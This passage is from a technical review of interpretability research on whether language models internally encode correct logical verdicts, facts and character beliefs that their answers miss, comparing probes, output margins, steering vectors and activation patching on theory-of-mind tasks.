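In miscalibration, the output scores contain the verdict, but it is lost when the cut-off is applied. In misalignment, which the paper also calls concealment, the activations contain the verdict, but the margin depends on a direction that doesn't capture it. Absence means that a linear probe finds no more than the margin does. Since a linear probe can miss information, this result doesn't prove that the activations lack the verdict.

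To check that their method could show when a model had not computed a verdict, the researchers built a maze task. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the model is asked whether a stated final position is correct. Every wrong position is the correct endpoint of some other path, so the stated position alone does not reveal the answer, and a probe given only that position scored exactly 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581. The model had barely computed the position, so the probe detected almost nothing.

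On paths of two or three moves, the probe reached 0.704 and the margin only 0.587. Villuri and colleagues present this as a smaller version of the logic result, but the margin had only 43% of the probe's advantage over chance on the short mazes (0.087 out of 0.204), compared with 83% on the logic problems (0.387 out of 0.464). Misalignment is therefore a large part of the loss in the short mazes, and the paper's general claim that most "hidden knowledge" is already in the output scores depends on the task.

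The short mazes also show that a model can have both a partly misaligned margin and a badly placed cut-off. The size of each gap is more informative than the diagnostic label.

### Failures in larger models

Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had almost no offset on the logic problems.

| Measurement | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
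| Accuracy, choosing between YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, free reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, margin with fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model when it could reply freely. In 113 of its 1,200 replies it wrote neither YES nor NO, and the researchers counted these as wrong. The margins between its YES and NO scores were nearly as accurate as its probe, so the loss came between the scores and the text. Someone who read only the replies might have concluded that the larger model was worse at logic.

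Arbitrary answer symbols caused a different failure. When the 4B model was told to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, its margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options, which is an almost perfect ranking in reverse. Changing the cut-off can't fix this, because the model has attached the verdict to the wrong symbol. Belief tests such as BigToM also ask for option letters, but they put the text of each option beside its letter.

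The 4B model gave 82 wrong answers, and a probe trained on other argument structures recovered the right verdict on about 52 of them (63.4%). Studies of belief lack this kind of measurement on error trials. But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, against the model's 93.2%, so it must also have been wrong on about 30 problems that the model answered correctly. Some of the recovered verdicts may be information that the answer left out, while others may only reflect that two imperfect classifiers make different mistakes.

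The study is also limited to artificial problems in English and models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers did not test whether changing the offset inside the network would change the answers.

### Causal questions with only probes and answers

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, report a much larger gap. They used 80 questions about invented worlds in which the evidence contradicts common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. In every model they tested, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, probes identified the answer supported by the evidence, and their accuracy was at least 0.969. The accuracy of the models' Yes/No answers was between 0.350 and 0.525. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the right causal direction but don't express it in their answers.

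Ding and Zhang don't report an AUC for the Yes/No margin, so their headline figures can't be used to separate miscalibration from misalignment. An offset is clearly possible for some models. Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B-Chat answered Yes to all 80 questions, as Qwen3-0.6B did on the logic problems. Both scored 0.475, because Yes is correct for 47.5% of the items. Ding and Zhang cite that percentage as evidence against a blanket preference for Yes, but it doesn't rule one out for these two models. An offset can't fully explain the result for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which answered Yes 42.5% of the time and still did worse than chance.

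They also passed the activations of earlier layers through the model's output weights and got balanced accuracies of 0.500 to 0.583. They take this to mean that the model does not yet treat the information as an answer in those layers. But balanced accuracy depends on the cut-off, so an offset could produce the same figures.

When Ding and Zhang tried to recalibrate Qwen2.5-7B by fitting a cut-off to its Yes/No log-odds, a single value near −6 separated the calibration items perfectly. They dismiss this fit as an artifact. Perfect separation can indeed happen by accident in a small or one-sided set, but a large threshold offset would also look like this.

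Qwen2.5-7B was right on 98.8% of the items when it had to choose between "A causes B" and "B causes A" as two lettered options, but on only 26.3% when it was asked a plain Yes/No question. This suggests that the information can reach the output. But as the paper describes these items, the first option was always correct in the lettered form, and Yes was always correct in the Yes/No form. A model could therefore score well on one and badly on the other just by favoring the first option and the answer No. A tendency to choose the letter A doesn't fully explain the gap, since the same model scored under 40% on another lettered version in which A was also correct.

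The probe is also open to doubt. Each item was paired with one that swapped cause and effect, so the probe's label depended partly on the form of the question, which Ding and Zhang list as a limitation. Probes trained on one wording and tested on another averaged 0.672, with several near chance. Ding and Zhang therefore rely more on a set of controlled questions that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. On that set, the probe on Qwen2.5-14B and the model's Yes/No answers were both right every time, so the better-controlled questions show no mismatch in that model.

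Ding and Zhang took 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly and patched the activations at the final position, replacing them with those from a question it had answered correctly. The answer became right in 57% of cases, compared with 31% when the replacement came from a random question. But they patched after the last layer, where the activations at that position completely determine the next word. The model would give the other question's answer whatever the original activations contained, so the result is little evidence of whether the right answer was stored there.

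### Facts that the output scores rank wrongly

A study of factual knowledge is better evidence that activations can contain information missing from the output scores. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and measured how often a score ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one.

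One study compared a linear probe with three scores based on the model's output: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the model is asked whether a proposed answer is correct. The probe ranked answers better than all three for all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its ranking performance was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B and 14% for Llama-3-8B.

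A threshold offset cannot produce this result, because the comparisons are between answers to the same question, and adding a constant to all their scores does not change their ranking. In one example, Gemma had to name the maker of the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. The model's probability of writing "BMW" was 0.761, compared with 0.012 for "Volvo". When it judged the answers one by one, "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" tied at 0.980. Only the probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones. For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model produced no correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

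The comparison still favors the probe somewhat. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 questions with labeled answers, whereas the output scores had no training. They define hidden knowledge as an internal score that beats every possible output score, but they tested three. Combining those three, with weights fitted to the same 2,000 questions, would make the comparison fairer. Villuri and colleagues also warn about probes on generated text. When their models wrote out conclusions, ten surface features such as length and format predicted correctness about as well as a probe did, or better. This is probably less of a problem when the answers are short names of the right type, but Gekhman and colleagues' main results don't compare the probe with surface features.

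When a model answers a factual question, some candidate words can also start with an advantage over others that no single cut-off removes. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) splits the margin between the correct word and the highest-scoring wrong word into a baseline, averaged over questions, and a part specific to the question. Across eight models, the baseline favored the wrong word in 67% to 82% of failures, and common words tended to have higher baselines. Yet removing the direction in the activations associated with word frequency made the correct word score highest in only 2% to 5% of failures. Raising the support for the correct word to its usual level in successful answers worked in 83% to 92% of failures, but this edit requires knowing the correct word in advance. Even with this edit, no more than 38% of the full answers were correct, because the model often began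 correctly and continued wrongly.

The studies of logic and facts support both miscalibration and misalignment, while *Causal Tongue-Tie* does not distinguish between them. None of these tasks involves a character's belief, so the results show ways a model could lose a belief before answering, but not that any model loses one in these ways.

### What a belief study would have to measure

The published belief scores allow a rough estimate of how much of the mismatch an offset could explain. Mistral scored 95% on true beliefs and 33% on false ones, so it gave the new state in 95% of true-belief stories and 67% of false-belief stories. Its answers therefore varied with the character's belief. If the margins in both conditions follow normal distributions with equal spread, these rates correspond to a margin AUC of about 0.80, and the best cut-off would score about 73% in each condition, compared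 with the best probe's average of 78%. On this estimate, an offset could account for most of Mistral's mismatch.

The same calculation gives a different result for DeepSeek-7B-Chat, which scored 73% and 47%. Its average is 60%, and the best cut-off would raise that only to about 61%, although its probes were about as good as Mistral's. If this calculation is right, DeepSeek's margin lacks information that its activations contain. InternVL2.5, the image model that did worst in Majumdar and colleagues' test, was slightly more likely to answer that the agent saw the event when the agent had not seen it than when the agent had, so moving a cut-off would not help it either.

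These estimates use only the models' answers, and the assumption about the distributions may be wrong. The estimates also leave out the last step of the path, which is where Mistral's 13 replies with the wrong letter but the right belief belong.

Belief studies still lack a cross-tabulation of probes and answers. An experimenter could make one and add the two logits, which would replace the estimates with measurements. The probe and the cut-off should both come from other stories, with the same number of labeled examples for each. Each correct answer should appear equally often under each letter, so that a preference for (a) isn't mistaken for a preference for the facts. The stories also need to rule out shortcuts. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) uses stories in which copying, following familiar templates or choosing the latest place mentioned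 does not give the right answer.

The experimenter should also compare the two versions of each story. A model may strongly prefer "crushed tomatoes" in one story and only weakly prefer "almond milk" in another. A single cut-off for all stories would then fail to separate the two conditions, even if the margin always moved the right way when the character missed the change. Subtracting the true-belief margin from the false-belief margin of the same story removes any preference that both versions share. If that difference is nearly always positive while the AUC across stories is low, the output scores respond to the condition, but preferences specific to each story hide the response in the AUC.

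The remaining test is to run a probe on the stories the model still gets wrong after the cut-off is corrected. If the probe does no better than chance, the activations add little to what the output scores already contain. If it recovers the character's belief in most of these stories, and the model's correct answers don't account for the probe's success, the stories are candidates for misalignment.

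## Correcting answers by steering activations

A probe may find the right belief in a model's activations even when the model answers wrongly, but this doesn't show whether the belief could have affected the answer. Steering tests that by changing the activations. Zhu and colleagues shifted the activations of some of Mistral's attention heads along a direction taken from their probes, and accuracy on false-belief stories rose from 33% to 66%. They conclude that belief representations play a "pivotal role" in the model's social reasoning.

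Steering might also have worked by making the model generally favor whatever was true before the change, or by supplying information the model had not computed.

### The intervention step by step

Zhu and colleagues used inference-time intervention, which other researchers had developed to make models answer more truthfully. They ranked the attention heads by probe accuracy on validation stories and kept the top 16. They then added α·s·θ (strength times standard deviation times direction) to the output of each of these heads every time the model computed the next token.

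Multiplying by s scales the push to each head's normal range. With α = 10, a head with a standard deviation of 0.2 gets a push of 2, and one with a standard deviation of 1 gets a push of 10. The researchers chose the number of heads and the strength by trying different combinations. The push is the same whether or not the character in the story saw the change.

They compared four directions:

- A random direction served as the control.
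- The protagonist direction pushes towards "this statement is true according to the character".
- The reversed oracle direction pushes towards "this statement is actually false".
- The joint direction comes from the four-class probe and pushes towards "true according to the character, but actually false".

The table gives the percentage of forward-belief questions that each model answered correctly. "Both" is the percentage of stories for which it got both versions right.

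| Direction | Mistral, true belief | Mistral, false belief | Mistral, both | DeepSeek, true belief | DeepSeek, false belief | DeepSeek, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Protagonist | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Reversed oracle | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| Joint | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The random direction had little effect, so the joint direction's effect does not come just from disturbing these heads. But this is a weak control, because a head's activations have many dimensions and a random direction will usually be almost perpendicular to anything that matters for the answer. A direction for some other feature of the story, such as which state came first, would be a stronger control.

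The protagonist direction did no better than the random one, although it is the direction most closely tied to what the character believes. Zhu and colleagues suggest that stronger signals about the facts may have overpowered it. Another explanation is that the direction marks a statement as true for the character without specifying which statement. If it is active throughout the answer, it may make "oat milk" and "almond milk" equally acceptable.

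The other two probe directions do favour one option. In these stories the false statement always describes the old state, so the reversed oracle direction pushes towards the old state without involving the character. Steering with this direction alone raised Mistral's false-belief accuracy by 16 points, about half of the joint direction's gain. The joint direction might also combine two simpler features, "this describes the old state" and "the character did not see the change". If so, it would push the model towards both in every story.

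### How much of the gain is bias

Signal detection theory separates two reasons accuracy can change. Sensitivity is how well someone tells two situations apart, and the criterion is how readily they give one of the responses. Zhu and colleagues did not do this analysis, but their published accuracies make it possible.

Let the response be naming the real state, such as almond milk after the swap. H is the share of true-belief stories in which the model does this, and F is the share of false-belief stories in which it does. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

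d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A larger d′ means better sensitivity. A negative criterion c means that the model favours the real state.

Without steering, Mistral named the real state in 95% of true-belief stories and 67% of false-belief stories. Steering with the joint direction lowered these shares to 85% and 34%. Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well the answers distinguished the two kinds of story, rose from 1.20 to 1.45. The bias toward naming the real state weakened, with c moving from −1.04 to −0.31.

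| Model and direction | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 95% | 67% | 1.20 | −1.04 |
| Mistral, random | 97% | 67% | 1.44 | −1.16 |
| Mistral, reversed oracle | 84% | 51% | 0.97 | −0.51 |
| Mistral, joint | 85% | 34% | 1.45 | −0.31 |
| DeepSeek, none | 73% | 53% | 0.54 | −0.34 |
| DeepSeek, joint | 63% | 26% | 0.98 | +0.16 |

Much of Mistral's gain comes from a shift in response bias. If d′ had stayed at 1.20 and only the criterion had moved, a model scoring 85% on true beliefs would have scored about 57% on false ones. The criterion shift therefore accounts for 24 of the 33 points. The other 9 come from the rise in d′, but the random direction raised d′ by just as much, because the model got two more true-belief stories right. With 100 stories in each condition, the standard error of the unsteered d′ is about 0.25, which is as large as the rise. The shift in the criterion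 is several times its standard error.

With steering, Mistral averages 75.5%, close to the earlier estimate that a better cut-off alone would give it about 73% in each condition. Steering may therefore have done little more than correct a misplaced cut-off.

The calculation assumes that the answer margins in both conditions are normally distributed with equal spread. If the spreads differ, d′ can change when only the cut-off moves. The calculation also assumes that every wrong answer names the other state. However, the grading program could not recognise an answer in some steered replies. These invalid replies count as errors in both conditions, which makes the steered model look less sensitive than it is.

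### What changed in the replies

Ten of Mistral's true-belief answers were graded correct without steering but incorrect with it. In the printed replies, three of these still gave the right letter, but in a format that the grading program missed. The other seven switched to the old state. Counting the three as correct raises true-belief accuracy to 88% and d′ to about 1.59.

The unsteered score also needs correcting because in 13 replies the model named the right belief but gave the wrong letter. Steering changed the letter in those replies but not the stated belief. Counting them as correct gives the unsteered model a d′ of about 1.54, which almost eliminates the difference in sensitivity between the steered and unsteered model. These figures are rough because the appendix prints only the replies whose grade changed, and some of the others may also pair a wrong letter with the right belief.

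Some steered replies suggest that the joint direction has to do with time. When Cheng misses a power cut, the steered model answers that he believes the projector is ready to use, and adds "(before the power outage)". Other replies end with "at the start of" or "at the time of reading". In a true-belief story, Hiro watches the wind snap branches off his bonsai tree, and the steered model answers that he believes the tree has overgrown branches, "(initially)". These replies are more natural if the push made the model describe the earlier situation than if it made the model attend to what Hiro knows.

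DeepSeek's results need a different explanation. Its d′ rose from 0.54 to 0.98, but the share of stories for which it answered both versions correctly rose only from 37% to 38%, less than with the random direction.

| DeepSeek | Both right | Only true belief right | Only false belief right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 37% | 36% | 10% | 17% |
| Joint direction | 38% | 25% | 36% | 1% |

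After steering, the model answered exactly one version correctly for 61% of the stories. Its average accuracy rose because there were almost no stories where it got every version wrong.

A preference for one letter would explain part of this. At least 47 of DeepSeek's 59 changed answers moved from (b) to (a). Eleven of those moved from the old state to the new one, the opposite of what the joint direction should do. The appendix also prints at least eleven stories in both versions, and each has the same right letter in both. A model that always picks (b) in such a story gets both versions wrong when (a) is right. Weakening a preference for (b) could therefore remove those double failures and raise d′ without improving how the model tracks beliefs.

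Letter preference cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the answers that switched to (a) also switched to the old state, as did the few that switched from (a) to (b). The joint direction seems to have pushed DeepSeek towards both (a) and the old state.

### Transfer to other questions

If the direction represents beliefs, steering along it should also improve answers to other questions that depend on beliefs. Zhu and colleagues tested this by applying the joint direction from the forward-belief task to BigToM's other two tasks.

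| Mistral, forward-belief direction | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, no steering | 92% | 30% | 26% |
| Actions, steered | 90% | 40% | 33% |
| Backward belief, no steering | 91% | 22% | 16% |
| Backward belief, steered | 73% | 38% | 22% |

Steering worked better for actions, where false-belief accuracy rose by 10 points and true-belief accuracy fell by only 2. On backward-belief questions, true-belief accuracy fell slightly more than false-belief accuracy rose. The model also became worse at telling the two conditions apart, with d′ falling from 0.57 to 0.31. Using a direction from the backward-belief task itself lowered d′ further, to 0.13.

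The same direction raised Mistral's false-belief score on ToMi from 63.8% to 71.0%, although the score across all ToMi questions rose by only about 2 points. So the effect is not limited to BigToM's wording. But a direction that only pushed the model towards the old state would also transfer, because ToMi's false beliefs are also about where an object used to be.

Zhu and colleagues also checked whether steering harmed unrelated abilities. Mistral's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, was 57.5% without steering and 57.7% with it, and three language tests showed similarly small changes. These results rule out general damage but provide little evidence about bias, because the tests don't require the model to choose between an earlier and a later state of the world.

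The words that influence the joint direction are better evidence for a link to beliefs. The researchers calculated how strongly each word in a story affects the activations along this direction. The most influential parts were the character's desire and first action, the event that changes the world, and the phrase about whether the character noticed. These are the right parts for working out the character's belief, but a mixture of "old state" and "did not see" would depend on them too.

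### Contrasting right and wrong beliefs

Bortoletto and colleagues found much larger gains with a method called contrastive activation addition, which needs no probes. They ran the model on each training story twice, once with a statement of the right belief and once with a statement of the wrong one. The steering vector for a layer is the average difference between the two:

v = average of [activations with the right belief − activations with the wrong belief]

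They multiplied v by a strength α and added the result to the residual stream at every token after the prompt. For Llama-2-70B, this takes 80 vectors, one per layer, whereas inference-time intervention needs 5,120 probes. They scored the answers by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the options, so badly formatted replies did not affect the scores.

| Forward belief | False belief, before | False belief, after | Both, before | Both, after |
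|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44% | 71% | 44% | 54% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 56% | 72% | 55% | 57% |
| Llama-2-13B | 44% | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 56% | 94% | 47% | 91% |
| Llama-2-70B | 87% | 97% | 78% | 95% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 75% | 97% | 56% | 89% |

Inference-time intervention improved the same models' scores far less. For example, it raised Llama-2-13B-chat's false-belief score from 56% to 65% and Llama-2-70B-chat's by one percentage point.

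The scores reported for a model do not always come from the same steering setting. For Llama-2-7B, the true-belief score comes from steering layer 11 with a strength of 2, the false-belief score from layer 31 with a strength of 1, and the score for answering both correctly from layer 0 with a strength of 2. Someone using the model would have to pick one setting without knowing whether the character's belief was true. Choosing the best of many layers and strengths for each score also makes it more likely that a high score is partly luck. Only Llama-2-13B-chat has all three forward-belief scores from one setting, layer 12 with a strength of 1. With that setting, true-belief accuracy rose from 84% to 97%, false-belief accuracy from 56% to 94%, and accuracy on both together from 47% to 91%.

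A shift in the model's preference between the old and new states cannot explain that result, because its sensitivity (d′) rose from 1.15 to 3.44 while its response bias (c) moved only from −0.42 to −0.16. A fixed preference for one letter cannot explain it either, since no letter is right nearly that often.

The results for the smaller models are less convincing. Llama-2-7B's best score on both versions was 54% on all three BigToM tasks. Inference-time intervention raised the scores of Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B from 44% to 54% on every measure in every task. The models may have switched from always picking one letter to always picking the other. This would not account for every item, since the two figures add up to 98% rather than 100%, but it is more plausible than two models improving by the same amount on nine different scores.

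Bortoletto and colleagues also report a control task, in which an irrelevant event replaces the one that changes the world. Steering improved the scores of all 12 models, which they take as evidence that steering doesn't harm other abilities. But every model has the same scores on this task as on the true-belief task, both before and after steering, with the same layers and strengths. Different questions are very unlikely to give the same 24 scores, so one set of results may be a copy of the other.

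They also tested the vectors on the other BigToM tasks. Llama-2-13B-chat's score on both versions rose from 31% to 87% for backward beliefs but only from 38% to 54% for actions. The answers offered in the forward- and backward-belief tasks are sentences about beliefs, such as "Noor believes the milk pitcher contains oat milk", while those in the action task are not. The vector may therefore be partly tied to sentences about beliefs. Predicting an action from a belief also requires knowing what the character wants, which would make the action task harder in any case.

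### Training a model to produce better activations

A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's activations. Li, Shi and Deng (2026) also call their method in *CoSToM* steering, but it changes the model's weights. They used dialogues in which two people negotiate over items such as food, water and firewood, or one person tries to persuade another.

The method uses two copies of the same model. One copy, the encoder, reads the dialogue. The researchers insert its activations from a chosen layer into the other copy, the decoder, which is asked what the speakers believe, want or intend. They first did this without any training, to find which layers' activations helped the decoder answer best.

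On the negotiation dialogues, the decoder's accuracy on beliefs peaked at 27.9% for Llama-3-8B and 28.1% for Qwen2.5-7B, both from layer 2. Its accuracy on desires reached 41%. Accuracy was much higher on the persuasion dialogues, at up to 81% for beliefs in Qwen2.5-7B.

Accuracy was usually highest in the earliest layers, and Li and colleagues conclude that the models encode mental states mainly there. That conclusion is doubtful because the decoder is a complete language model and can work out the answer itself. The encoder's first layers have barely begun to process the dialogue, so their activations still contain most of the original words, which the decoder can use. The same problem arises when a probe does the inference, but the decoder is far more capable than a linear probe. Inference by the decoder would also explain why the best layers here come before the middle layers in which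 Zhu and colleagues could read the protagonist label.

In the training stage, the decoder answers the same kind of question, and the training compares its answer with the correct label:

loss = −log P(correct label | encoder's activations, question)

Training keeps the decoder's weights fixed and adjusts adapters, small sets of additional weights, in the encoder's layers up to the chosen one. When the researchers later ask for a negotiation or persuasion reply, the decoder receives the trained encoder's activations. Li and colleagues report that this improves the models' reasoning about mental states and the quality of their dialogue.

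Such gains are weak evidence about the original model. The adapters have thousands of weights and learn from many correct labels, so they could enable the encoder to infer mental states that it did not previously represent. Beliefs were readable in barely a quarter of the negotiation cases before training, so there is little sign that the original model had accurate beliefs it failed to express. A fixed vector is a better test because it is much less able to add a new ability. *CoSToM* was designed to improve models and may still be a good way to do so.

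### Whether the model already had the belief

For most of the results above, correcting an answer by steering doesn't show that the model had the belief right all along. The old state is always the right answer to the false-belief questions in those stories, so a push towards it corrects the answers whether or not the model has tracked the character. The model only has to supply the old state, which the story states outright.

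The steering vector is the same whether or not Noor saw the swap, so it carries no information about which version is in the prompt. If the steered model correctly answers "almond milk" in one version and "oat milk" in the other, and a letter preference doesn't account for it, the difference must come from how the model processes the story. Llama-2-13B-chat answered both versions correctly for most stories.

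The argument is stronger because Bortoletto and colleagues added their steering vector only after the prompt. In these models, later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, so the activations over the story were the same with and without steering. The information the steered model used to tell the two versions apart was therefore already available when the unsteered model answered wrongly.

However, the model may not have represented Noor's belief before its activations were steered. The activations could contain the two kinds of milk and the fact that Noor did not see the swap, without combining them into "Noor believes it is oat milk". Steering may have led the later layers to combine them for the first time. Similarly, a child who fails a false-belief question may get it right when told to think about what Sally saw. The hint works only because the child remembers the story and can draw the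 inference, but the child may not have drawn it before the hint. The result for Llama-2-13B-chat is good evidence that the model can infer the belief, and weaker evidence that it had done so when it answered wrongly.

Adding a direction also doesn't show that the model relies on it without steering. Testing that requires removing the direction. If the model tracks beliefs along the direction, removal should make it worse at telling the two versions apart, whereas if the direction only carries a preference for the old state, removal should mainly shift the criterion.

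Different stories could separate a character's belief from the old state more directly. Suppose a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk, and someone then tells Noor that the pitcher contains soy milk. Her false belief now matches neither the old contents nor the new ones. Steering the model towards the old state would produce "oat milk", while steering it to follow Noor's belief should produce "soy milk".

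A story with two characters would be another good test. If Noor misses the swap and her manager watches it, the same push should lead the model to answer "oat milk" for Noor and "almond milk" for the manager. A general push towards "did not see" would tend to produce "oat milk" for both.

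## Tracing the route to right and wrong answers

Unlike a fixed steering vector, patched activations can carry information about what a particular character saw. If two stories differ in only one detail, and copying activations from the model's run on one story into its run on the other changes its answer, the copied activations must have carried information about that detail.

It is easier to show that activations affect an answer than to find out what information they carry. Suppose a story has oat milk swapped for almond milk, and a model is asked which one Noor thinks is there. The model answers "oat milk" when Noor misses the swap and "almond milk" when she sees it. Copying the last token's activations from the first run into the second changes "almond milk" to "oat milk". Those activations may have held Noor's belief, a reference to the first drink in the story, or just the words "oat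 milk". To tell these apart, the experimenter needs a second story in which each would lead to a different answer.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, applied this method to correct answers. They wrote an algorithm that would solve the task and worked out what it would answer if one of its intermediate values came from the other story in a pair. Then they swapped the activations that should hold that value and checked whether the model gave the same answer as the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of story pairs in which the two answers matched.

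### Following one story through the model

In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and Carla then fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. Under the prompt's rules, characters have beliefs only about what they did themselves or could observe, and the answer is otherwise "unknown". If no sentence specifies who can see whom, the right answer for Bob's belief about the cup is "unknown".

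The researchers tested 15 models on such stories. Only Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored above 80% both with and without sentences about who can see whom. Llama-3-70B scored 92% and 95%. The swapping experiments used these three models. Each experiment used 80 story pairs and included only stories that the model answered correctly. The layer numbers below are for Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers.

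The proposed mechanism depends on how attention heads choose where to look. A head computes a query vector q at the current token and a key vector k at every earlier token, and gives each earlier token a weight:

weight ∝ exp(q·k / √d)

Here d is the length of the two vectors. A head copies most from the tokens whose keys best match its query. Prakash and colleagues found that the model uses this matching to retrieve information from the story. It leaves one copy of a label next to the information (the address) and carries another copy to the question (the pointer). When the two match, an attention head fetches the information stored beside the address. The researchers call this a lookback.

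For the question about Carla, the steps are:

1. The model numbers the characters, objects and drinks by order of appearance. Carla is the second character, the cup is the second object and coffee is the second drink.
2. It copies the numbers of Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", which now holds "second character, second object, second drink".
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the model brings their numbers to the last token of the prompt. They match the numbers at "coffee", and the last token receives "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
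4. The model uses "second drink" to find the token "coffee" again and fetch the word itself. This is the answer lookback.

Each row of the table describes a swap that should change the answer from "coffee" to something else. In the other story used for the first two rows, Carla fills her cup with tea before Bob fills his bottle with water, so the right answer is the first drink, tea.

| Activations taken from the other story | Predicted answer | Layers where the prediction held |
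|---|---|---|
| Last token, if it holds "first drink" | Beer | 34 to 52 |
| Last token, if it holds the word | Tea | After 56 |
| Both drink tokens, from the same story with its two sentences reversed | Beer | 33 to 38 |
| Character and object tokens, with the drink tokens held fixed | Beer | 20 to 34 |

The first row is the best evidence for the mechanism. "Beer" is not the right answer to either story, so the swap can't have carried over a finished answer. Carrying over a reference to the first drink explains the result, because the first drink in Carla and Bob's original story is beer. The effect was consistent across those layers, and the later swap to "tea" worked in all 80 pairs. The "beer" result also avoids the problem with Ding and Zhang's patching after the last layer.

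As a check on the last row, the researchers also let the drink tokens change. The answer stayed "coffee", as the algorithm predicts, because both halves of the ticket had changed together.

Prakash and colleagues also looked for smaller parts of the activations that would have the same effect. An earlier version of their paper lists a part with 14 dimensions for the drink tokens and one with 167 for the character and object tokens. They trained the selection of these parts to produce the predicted answer, so the swaps of whole vectors are safer evidence.

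### When one character sees another

In some stories, Bob can observe Carla's actions, so his belief about the cup changes from "unknown" to coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback for these stories, in which the model attaches a label to the sentence about who can see whom and carries a copy of the label to the question. By matching the two, the model brings information about Carla into the question about Bob and can then retrieve the drink she poured.

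To test this, they ran the model on stories in which Bob cannot see Carla and inserted activations from stories in which he can. Replacing the activations of the visibility sentences in layers 10 to 23 changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the right drink. Replacing those of the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, neither replacement worked alone, but both together did. The researchers conclude that the model needs both halves of the ticket in those layers.

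The gap could also appear if the information moved gradually, with some of it still in the sentence and some already at the question. The joint swap replaces the visibility sentences and everything after them, so it should succeed either way. The researchers also say they are speculating that the fetched information is the observed character's number. The visibility lookback is therefore less certain than the other two.

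### How narrow the stories are

For these stories, the swaps show that the correct answers depend on the link between the right character, the right object and its contents. A model that always named the first or last drink would not respond to the swaps this way.

But nobody in the stories has a false belief. The contents of a container never change, so a character either knows them or has no belief about them. A model could answer the questions using a rule that names a drink only if the character poured it or could watch someone pour it. Using this rule requires tracking what each character knows, but not distinguishing a character's belief from a fact that contradicts it.

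BigToM includes stories with false beliefs, and Prakash and colleagues repeated some of the swaps on it with Llama-3-70B. When they swapped the sentence about what the character sees between a true-belief and a false-belief story, the model's answer changed to the other state. In another test, they took the last token's activations from an unrelated story in which the right answer was the first of two states. When they inserted these activations into layers 33 to 51 of a run where the right answer was "almond milk", the model answered "oat milk", the first state in that story. The model therefore seems to select the first or second state before it retrieves the name of the drink.

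In BigToM, the first state is also the old one. A steering vector that pushed the model towards "first" at this stage would make it favour the old state in every story, as steering seems to have done in Mistral. There appears to be no published test of whether the steering directions are related to this reference to "first".

The researchers describe the BigToM results as preliminary. In BigToM, the information also sits in different dimensions of the activations than in the stories about Bob and Carla. When the researchers extended those stories to three characters and three objects, all three models could answer if no character saw another, but none could do so consistently once the text described who saw whom.

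Other models may reach their answers differently. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, OLMo-2-13B could report where a character believes an object is, but not that the same character had put it there. A model that linked characters, objects and locations as Llama does should be able to report both.

### Answering from the wrong perspective

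All of these swaps concern correct answers. Researchers have done less work on wrong answers to first-order questions, which ask what one character believes about the world. The closest research is on how a model chooses between the value a character believes and the real one.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* uses texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models store both colours in much the same way. A part of the activations trained to control answers about Anna's belief had 87% to 95% as much control over answers about reality. The choice between the two colours depends instead on activity at the last token of the question, which the researchers call a router.

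They took the router's activity from a text about another object in another colour and inserted it into the run. Each model then ended the prompt with the believed colour instead of the real one in all 90 test items. The colour from the other text never appeared, so the inserted activity had switched the model's perspective without giving it a new colour.

Removing the belief router had the opposite effect. Accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to zero for OLMo-2-7B and from 60% to zero for Qwen2.5-7B. The answers moved towards the real colour, which is the usual error in a false-belief test. The models also mostly gave the real colour when the prompt just continued "The cup is", without mentioning Anna. These results suggest that a model gives the real colour by default when it fails to select the character's perspective, even though the believed colour is still available in its activations.

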